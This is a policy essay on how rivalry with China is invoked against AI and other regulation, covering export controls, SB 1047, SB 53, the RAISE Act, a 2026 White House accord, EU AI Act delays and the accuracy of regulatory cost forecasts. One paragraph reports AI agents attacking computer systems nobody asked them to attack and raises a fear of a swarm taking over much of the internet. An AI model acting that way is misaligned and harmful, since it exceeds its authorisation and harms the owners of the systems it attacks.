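Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the same case in terms of rivalry, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. This is a perversity argument in Hirschman's sense, a claim that a rule meant to hold China back will make China stronger.

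Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that export controls had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to 50 per cent, and later that its share of advanced chips there had fallen to zero. Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, gave a House committee less dramatic figures in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*. He said that Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and that Chinese companies supplied 41 per cent in 2025. Nvidia's share therefore fell by at least 31 percentage points, but foreign companies still made most of the AI chips sold in China that year.

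China's chipmakers are also expanding. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon plans to make 500,000. Chan believes that the American controls sharply accelerated this work, but China had already announced in 2014 that it wanted to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that the United States was willing to sell, so American rules did not cause all of Nvidia's losses.

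Nvidia can lose market share in China without losing money when customers elsewhere are waiting for chips, because it can sell them the ones it would have sent to China. It loses more in the long run if Chinese programmers get used to Huawei's chips and software and Huawei then competes with Nvidia in other countries.

Defenders of the controls reply that the restrictions have kept Chinese AI companies short of computing power. In April 2026, Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. However, Chinese companies have less capital as well as fewer chips. China's factories also struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers because they cannot buy the best equipment for printing circuits.

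The two cases are compatible. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Which effect matters more depends partly on how soon AI will become decisive. A delay now is worth losing a market if a lead of a year or two could settle the contest, but keeping foreign customers on American chips may be worth more if AI spreads slowly through the economy, as electricity did. The answer also depends on how Chinese companies have stayed so close. Chan thinks they probably combined methods including smuggling chips, using computing power abroad, making their models more efficient and training them on the outputs of better American ones. Better enforcement should widen the gap if smuggled and rented chips mattered most, but it will do less if more efficient software did.

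This evidence did not change enough between April and July 2025 to explain why the administration stopped and then allowed H20 sales. Huang had lobbied Trump in person, and Sacks's argument gave the administration a security reason to agree with Huang. The controls had also become a bargaining tool. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the July decision to a deal in which China would resume exports of the rare-earth magnets that American manufacturers needed. The 25 per cent charge on the H200 gave the government revenue from sales it had previously treated as dangerous.

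Chip controls determine who can obtain the chips, but they set no safety requirements for American companies that use them. Although people sometimes count the controls as AI regulation, they do not protect the public in the way that a limit on solvents protects workers. Some early supporters did worry about dangerous AI and hoped that a secure lead would give American developers time to be careful. The controls do not require developers to take that time, and politicians who favour strict controls on China can also cite the race as a reason not to regulate American AI companies.

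## How are these arguments used against AI rules?

American technology companies cited competition with China to oppose privacy and antitrust proposals before they used the same argument against AI safety laws. The argument has had mixed success. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one a year later. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, and President Trump then tried to discourage those laws by executive order. When the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, Trump answered that America had to beat China and settled for a voluntary accord with six companies. European governments have delayed parts of their AI law, mostly out of concern for their own industry. China softened its rules on generative AI in 2023, partly to promote growth.

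### From privacy to AI

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. He warned of falling behind Chinese competitors in facial recognition. A photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Transformer dates the fear of falling behind China to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

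The parties in Congress disagreed for years about whether a federal privacy law should override state laws and whether individuals could sue under it. That disagreement explains why Congress never passed a general privacy law better than Zuckerberg's warning does. Facebook switched off facial recognition on its social network in 2021, after paying $650 million to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law.

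The antitrust bills that twelve former security officials opposed in 2021 would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the main one by 16 votes to 6, with support from both parties, but Senate leaders never brought it to a floor vote. The warning about China may have contributed, but the companies also ran advertisements telling voters they would lose services they liked.

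By then AI companies had cited the race with China to win military contracts and to argue both for and against export controls, as well as to resist regulation, according to *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors. One co-author summarised the paper for Transformer, a publication that another co-author edits. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman had told intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI as capable as people) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that he was making a sales pitch.

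This evidence shows that companies use the argument, but it is harder to tell whether it persuades officials. Shakeel Hashim, one of the co-authors, told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". That is a reasonable inference, though lobbyists also repeat messages just to please their clients. The investor Marc Andreessen gave more direct evidence in the same article, saying that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China and begin talking about the need for American companies to win. He was describing private conversations, which are better evidence than speeches, but he also has an interest in seeming persuasive.

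In an essay against AI safety regulation, Andreessen wrote, apparently sincerely, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's reply that the supposed Chinese race to superintelligence is a story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is compatible with China wanting to lead in AI and threatening American interests with it, but not with China racing to build a superintelligence that would secure permanent dominance.

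### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care caused a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

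Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led the opposition. It paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the campaign, the firm also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist.

Concern about China was only one of the objections to SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents, who included the well-known AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, also called the bill vague and predicted that it would hurt startups and concentrate power in a few rich companies. They objected especially to holding developers liable for what other people did with their models. Midha (2024) made this liability his main argument against the bill in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published on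 Andreessen Horowitz's website.

OpenAI also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The AI Now Institute notes that within fifteen months Altman had gone from calling regulation "essential" before Congress to lobbying against a safety provision. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its headquarters. This answered the threat to leave, but it did not fully answer the argument about China. The bill would not have applied to a Chinese laboratory that sold nothing in California. Whether that mattered depended on how much the audits and safety plans would have slowed the laboratory's American competitors, and the campaign's slogan included no estimate of this.

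Both houses of California's legislature passed SB 1047 by wide margins, so these arguments failed there. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people used them. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He did not mention China, and he raised national security only to say that California had a role in regulating it.

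Newsom did worry that the bill would hurt the AI industry. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Two weeks earlier, he had spoken publicly about the bill's "chilling effect" on developers who publish their models for anyone to use.

Newsom's later conduct casts doubt on his main stated reason for the veto. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The new law dropped the duty to hire auditors, the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophes, which companies had fought hardest. The competitiveness argument therefore probably contributed to the veto. There is no sign that the claim about China did more than add to the general opposition. Newsom's ties to the industry and his national ambitions could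 also explain the decision, and neither would appear in a veto message.

### The moratorium and the December 2025 order

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the clause said companies could not keep up with China while obeying fifty sets of rules.

Hardly anyone in the Senate disputed that America should win. At a hearing that month, the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, said "we want to win against China". Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the exchange as evidence that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulation. But wanting to beat China did not commit a senator to supporting the moratorium.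 Cruz went on to write the Senate's version of it, and Cantwell fought it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, decided the outcome by abandoning a deal she had made with Cruz for a five-year moratorium with exceptions. She said it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Seventeen Republican governors had also written to oppose the moratorium as an attack on states' rights. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

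Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, because once the deal collapsed and the moratorium was lost, its supporters, including Cruz, voted to drop it so that the rest of the bill could pass. Still, the rivalry argument failed even in a Senate whose majority was sympathetic to it. Blackburn and the governors could name the laws at stake and the people a moratorium would leave unprotected, and Congress was offering nothing to replace those laws.

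Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach a similar ban to the annual defence bill. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called the idea "a subsidy to Big Tech", and the leaders left the ban out.

Trump then acted alone, issuing an order on 11 December 2025. In it, he declared that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules, except those on child safety. That exception answered part of Blackburn's objection.

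A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stopped them. Winning the AI race was the order's stated purpose and probably one of the reasons Trump issued it. Its influence is hard to judge because he did not have to persuade anyone, and the technology investors who advised him also had commercial reasons to want pre-emption.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

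When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state design something better (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Wiener based SB 53 largely on the experts' recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and said that California could protect its communities while its AI industry continued to thrive.

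New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with outside audits | Developer must publish it | Developer must publish it |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required | Not required |
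| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both laws that passed place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which removed most of the objection about startups. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company that size, so the laws depend mostly on publicity and on protection for employees who report dangers.

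Opponents of state AI laws have argued that such laws would help China win the AI race. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* quotes a similar statement about the RAISE Act from Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee's leaders said the act would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership" and that such bills threatened competitiveness, growth and national security.

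The argument about China did not defeat California's law or New York's, but it may have helped to weaken them. The changes can be traced in New York, where the original RAISE Act would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul removed the ban and cut the fines. Matching California's law answered the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, which does not depend on China because companies would rather obey one rule than two wherever their competitors are.

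Leading the Future raised more than $100 million for the 2026 elections, and Meta set up two committees. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The committee complained about China to reporters, but an affiliate's advertisements against Bores focused on the work that Palantir, his former employer, had done for immigration enforcement. The committee evidently thought that Democratic voters in Manhattan would care more about immigration enforcement than about China. The races are therefore a poor test of the argument about rivalry with China, because a candidate might have lost because of the money or the attack on his record, or won despite his views on AI.

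### The debate of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

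He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they could verify it.

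Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. In most earlier disputes, companies had warned officials that rules would make the country lose its lead, but this time the president warned the companies. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He also called the fears "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that could bankrupt them.

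Trump combined a counterframe with a denial that AI poses serious danger. If AI poses no such danger, even a small drawback is reason enough to reject a rule, and the argument about racing China is hardly needed. House Speaker Mike Johnson stayed closer to the rivalry argument. He acknowledged a need for balance but opposed a moratorium or heavy regulation "because we'll lose the race to China", according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

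Sacks, who had left his White House post, called Amodei's proposal an attempt at "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newcomers. He also said that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without permission. The first charge deserves attention because Anthropic was a leader in the market and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics of the industry were also suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition made AI more dangerous but did not want AI companies to police themselves. Sacks's second point overlooks Amodei's argument that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not, which is why Amodei wanted the others held to the same standard.

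Amodei (2026) accepts much of the rivalry argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and urged the government to keep its export controls on chips. He thinks the American lead makes it possible to slow down, and that the controls protect the lead in the meantime. Trump agrees with him about the rival but sees the lead as a reason not to slow down.

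Others rejected the shared premise. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States could not stop while China continued, but argued that Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had demonstrated it. Bauschard questioned how a small advantage in the best model would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026) took the opposite position from the political right, arguing that Amodei's own argument showed why a slowdown was nearly impossible.

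The rivalry argument assumes that the rival will not accept a similar restraint, but Trump's reasoning shifted when China became a possible partner. On 24 September President Xi Jinping visited the White House and urged that AI remain under human control, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Five days later Trump explained why he did not want to go much further: "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" This implies that the United States should refuse a mutual limit even if China would keep to it, since equal restraint might preserve less of an advantage than an open race. Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's position contrasted even with Xi's.

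The same day, 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies promised internal safety controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that some companies were already doing some of this.

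*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and binding rules, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' race.

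The accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law, so the rivalry argument seems to have helped postpone binding rules without preventing a response altogether. Another obstacle was that bipartisan Senate talks on AI legislation had stalled, though Cruz said he hoped to return to them after the November elections. The administration had also shown that it would restrain an American company when it saw a threat. In June, Garekar reports, it blocked two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their protections against hacking. It used export controls because it had no AI safety law to rely on.

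Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest legislation, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw AI that greatly surpasses people and pause the most advanced AI development. The bill has not become law, but that is weak evidence of the influence of arguments about China, because a bill from the left of the minority party had little chance in a Republican Congress anyway.

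The response to Sanders shows how the argument can shift from what a rule would do to whose side a speaker is on, which evidence about the rule's effects can't settle. Earlier in 2026 he had appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project said that China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that lawmakers who called for more regulation were falling for it.

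In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a way to control the overall pace.

### Europe delays its AI Act

No European country leads in building the most powerful AI, so European opponents of regulation have relied more on the competitiveness argument. In late 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with voluntary codes. France wanted to protect Mistral, a young company in Paris, and Germany wanted to do the same for Aleph Alpha. The final law kept binding rules, though its duties were lighter than the European Parliament had wanted. French President Emmanuel Macron remained unhappy and warned that "we will regulate things that we will no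 longer produce or invent".

The AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, so an American firm has to meet the same requirements as Mistral. That weakens Macron's argument in the European market, though it still partly holds elsewhere. The fixed cost of compliance also takes up a larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's.

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. He called Europe's slow growth an "existential challenge" and counted around 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. In securitization theory's terms, he presented an economic problem as a threat to survival. Most of his proposals concerned investment, energy and the fragmented European market, but opponents of regulation most often quoted the passages on rules.

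Five months later the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue. It said that governments and the Parliament were unlikely to agree on the text. That same week, US Vice President JD Vance warned at an international summit in Paris that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Axel Voss, a German conservative who was guiding the directive through the Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West" that would benefit large technology companies. Several governments had thought the directive unnecessary because the EU had just extended its product liability rules to software. The growth argument probably contributed to the withdrawal, but the proposal was also easy to give up because it had stalled.

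In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. In September Draghi too called for a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, and in November the Commission proposed one as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. European legislators adopted fixed new dates in 2026:

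| High-risk AI systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties of companies that make general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place.

The Commission's change of mind within five months is weaker evidence that the companies persuaded it than it looks, because the bodies writing the technical standards on how to comply were badly late. Companies would have had to obey rules before anyone could tell them precisely what the rules required, so even a government with no worries about growth might have postponed the date. The competitiveness argument did contribute, most visibly to the expansion of an administrative delay into a wider simplification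 package, which the Commission promoted by citing how much money it would save companies. More than 120 civil society groups condemned the package as a historic rollback of digital rights.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, offers a rough measure of how common such arguments are. Researchers there examined 100 news articles published around the final negotiations on the AI Act and three global AI summits between 2023 and 2025, and identified 249 instances of what they regarded as industry capture. One of the two most frequent kinds was promoting ideas such as "regulation stifles innovation". Lobbyists were especially active at these four events, so the articles will contain more lobbying than usual. The count also leaves out which officials the idea persuaded.

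### China's own version of the argument

Chinese officials have also weighed control of AI against growth. In April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, the country's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. It also gave them three months to retrain any model that produced forbidden content.

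Chinese companies and scholars objected that the draft would hold the industry back. The final version, which took effect on 15 August 2023, asked companies only to take effective measures to improve the accuracy of their data. It dropped the three-month deadline and the draft's specific fines, and exempted research and products that were not offered to the Chinese public. The regulator issued it jointly with six other bodies, including the state's economic planners, and added language encouraging innovation. At the time, the economy was recovering poorly from the pandemic, and Chinese developers were visibly behind OpenAI.

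This is a fairly clear case of the growth argument weakening a rule, since the changes match the objections. But the rule also partly protected the government itself, and officials did not relax censorship to help the industry compete. Companies still had to uphold "core socialist values" and undergo a security assessment before launching services that could influence public opinion.

American opponents of regulation can cite the episode, because it shows China adjusting its rules to avoid falling behind. But it also undermines the claim that China leaves its companies free, since even the softened rules required official review before release, which US law has never required.

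By late 2026 Chinese leaders were talking more about safety. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, according to China's account of the September summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. Xi gave up little by saying this, and China, as the country that is behind, has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. His words are better evidence that China would negotiate than that it would accept inspections. A week before the summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the obstacle to AI safety.

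American talk of an AI race may make Chinese restraint less likely. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when Trump published his AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. They now had to answer arguments about rivalry with America.

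## Do the predicted losses of jobs, trade and innovation happen?

Rules often cause some of the losses that their opponents predict, but the losses are usually much smaller than predicted. In 1974 the American plastics industry warned that a limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride could eliminate about two million jobs. Companies met the limit within 18 months, at about a quarter of the cost that the government's consultants had expected. In reviews of dozens of rules, regulators overestimated total costs more often than they underestimated them, partly because companies don't always comply. Some workers in polluting plants have lost their jobs and much of their pay because of clean air rules, but the rules have affected national employment much less. Europe's data protection law appears to have sharply reduced the number of new apps.

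### The vinyl chloride limit

Chemical companies turn vinyl chloride, a gas, into PVC, the plastic in many pipes, floors and cables. In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a liver cancer that affected no more than 30 Americans a year. By May, companies had reported 13 such deaths, according to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). In April, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million (ppm) to 50. Days later, an industry-funded study showed that 50 ppm caused the same cancer in mice. OSHA then proposed a limit of about 1 ppm, the lowest level instruments could reliably detect.

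The plastics industry's trade association said that plants could not operate at that level, and asked for an average of 10 ppm by October 1976. It also hired the consultants Arthur D. Little to estimate what losing the supply of PVC would do to the economy. That August, the trade article *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* reported their estimate of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs lost, about one in every 40 or 50 American jobs, and $65 billion to $90 billion in lost production a year.

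The consultants described what would happen if every PVC plant in the country shut at once and customers could find few substitutes for a year. In the notation used earlier for a factory that might leave, they estimated the loss *L*, while the industry simply asserted that the probability *p* was close to one. Goodyear similarly warned that it would lose 2,000 jobs if it had to stop making PVC resin.

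OSHA's own consultants were pessimistic too. They expected the price of vinyl chloride to rise by 4 per cent if plants that made the gas had to reach 2 to 5 ppm, but by 72 per cent if they had to reach the lowest detectable level. They thought PVC plants could not get below 10 to 15 ppm by engineering alone.

In October OSHA nevertheless set a limit of 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours, and required respirators wherever engineering controls could not meet it. The companies sued and lost. The Second Circuit noted that Goodrich had already cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months, and told the companies that they "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities".

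The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report for Congress, compared the forecasts with what happened. OSHA's consultants had predicted a total cost of about $1 billion, but the companies spent $228 million to $278 million. Most of their measures were predictable, such as sealing leaks and improving ventilation. But within a year they also had a new process called stripping, which removed leftover vinyl chloride from the resin and made production more efficient. Goodrich's engineer Fred Krause explained in *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Stripping of PVC Resins* that the company had a commercial reason to want this, because the leftover gas could escape in its customers' factories.

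Costs rose modestly and the industry lost a little capacity. American companies made 5.4 billion pounds of PVC a year at the time of the ruling and 15 billion by 2019, according to the Vinyl Institute's *Vinyl Industry Top-line Facts* (2019). Production might have grown even faster without the limit, but the chemical makers' association was wrong to predict in March 1974 that any limit below 50 ppm would mean "liquidation of a major industry". The quotation comes from the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign that collects such warnings.

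The $90 billion forecast was for lost production, so it can't be compared directly with the $278 million spent on compliance. The consultants' estimate of compliance costs was about four times too high. Nobody could test the forecast of lost production, because the plants never shut. Compliance still cost between $35,000 and $43,000, in the money of the time, for each of the roughly 6,500 workers who made vinyl chloride and PVC, although the limit also protected many people in factories that used the resin.

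### How accurate are cost forecasts?

The vinyl chloride case may not be typical, because it is famous for how wrong the forecasts were. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared regulators' forecasts with later estimates of the actual cost for 28 rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

Other researchers have repeated the exercise. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, by the economist David Simpson (2011), reviewed ten surveys, including one by the White House budget office and one by Hart Hodges of forecasts that came mainly from industry. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, by Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), examined 13 rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

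| Review published | Whose forecasts | Rules compared | Too high | Too low | Accurate or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 (Hodges) | Mainly industry's | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2000 | Regulators' | 28 | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| 2005 (White House) | Regulators' | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| 2021 | EPA's, for cost per unit | 13 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The reviews overlap, so the rows are not independent evidence. The forecasts Hodges studied stand out because 11 of the 12 were more than double the later figure, though some of those later figures were themselves forecasts, not actual spending.

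The EPA predicted the cost of reducing acid rain more accurately than industry did. A 1990 law made American power companies reduce their sulphur dioxide emissions and let them trade permits to emit it. Early industry forecasts of the cost were as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits sold for about $75 in 1997 and $150 in early 1999. The EPA had expected the programme to cost between $700 million and $1.5 billion a year. Fraas and colleagues report that the actual cost in 1995 and 1996 was $700 million to $900 million.

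Companies that oppose a rule have an obvious motive to exaggerate its cost. Harrington and colleagues' 1999 working paper contrasts regulation with public works, whose costs officials usually underestimate. An agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, so both benefit from a low estimate. But a company can also overestimate the cost of a rule honestly, because it has little reason to look for a cheaper method until it has to comply.

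Regulators also have reasons to overestimate the cost of a rule. OSHA has to convince a court that companies can meet a rule, so it bases its estimates on equipment that already exists. Agencies soften many rules late in the process without updating the forecast. Companies may also use the years of argument before a rule takes effect to find cheaper methods, as they did with ozone-depleting chemicals, so a forecast can turn out too high even if it was reasonable when it was made.

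Some rules cost less than expected because they achieve less than expected. Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. If someone invents a method that costs half as much, the total falls to $10 million and the public still gets all the protection it expected. If half of the plants ignore the rule, the total also falls to $10 million, but the public gets only half the protection. We can't tell from the total alone which happened. Harrington and colleagues found that regulators' forecasts of cost per unit, such as the cost per plant, were too low about as often as they were too high. The errors in total cost came largely from misjudging how much a rule would achieve, so the forecasts of benefits may have been too high as well.

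Those who called OSHA's 1978 limit on lead in workplace air unachievable were largely right about the companies that recycle lead from old batteries. OSHA expected these companies to rebuild their plants or adopt new smelting technology within five years. The technology did not spread, and the only American smelter to use one of the promising processes went bankrupt. In 1994, lead levels in most of these plants still exceeded the older limit, which was four times as high, and the companies protected workers mainly with respirators and better hygiene.

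Simpson, who worked at the EPA, doubts that regulators' forecasts are biased. Suppose that three rules in four turn out to cost $60 million and the fourth costs $220 million. The average is $100 million, so a regulator who forecasts $100 million every time will be right on average but too high three times out of four. Averaging the ratio of forecast to actual cost is also misleading. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, a forecast of $100 million is either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, and those ratios average 1.33. Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecast and actual costs and could not rule out that the forecasts were right on average. With so few pairs, he could easily have missed a real bias. Still, his argument means that officials should not just cut every forecast by a standard percentage.

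### Jobs in the plant and jobs in the country

Few researchers have checked individual forecasts of lost jobs. Economists have learned more by comparing places where the same law was strict with places where it was lenient. Under American clean air law, for example, a county that exceeds a national pollution limit must impose tougher rules on its polluting factories than a county that meets it.

Michael Greenstone (2002) used this difference in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, with records from the census of manufacturers. He found that between 1972 and 1987, polluting industries in the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs (about 39,000 a year) and $75 billion of output relative to those in the other counties.

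Greenstone's figure measures job losses in strict counties relative to the others, so it counts a job that moves from one to the other twice. Suppose a strict county and a lenient county each have 1,000 foundry jobs, and a rule moves 50 jobs from the first to the second. The strict county now has 950 jobs and the lenient one has 1,050, a gap of 100, although the country lost none. Greenstone recognised that his figure probably overstated the national loss for this reason. It does show that strict rules made polluting industries shrink or grow more slowly where they applied, so the threat local politicians saw was real.

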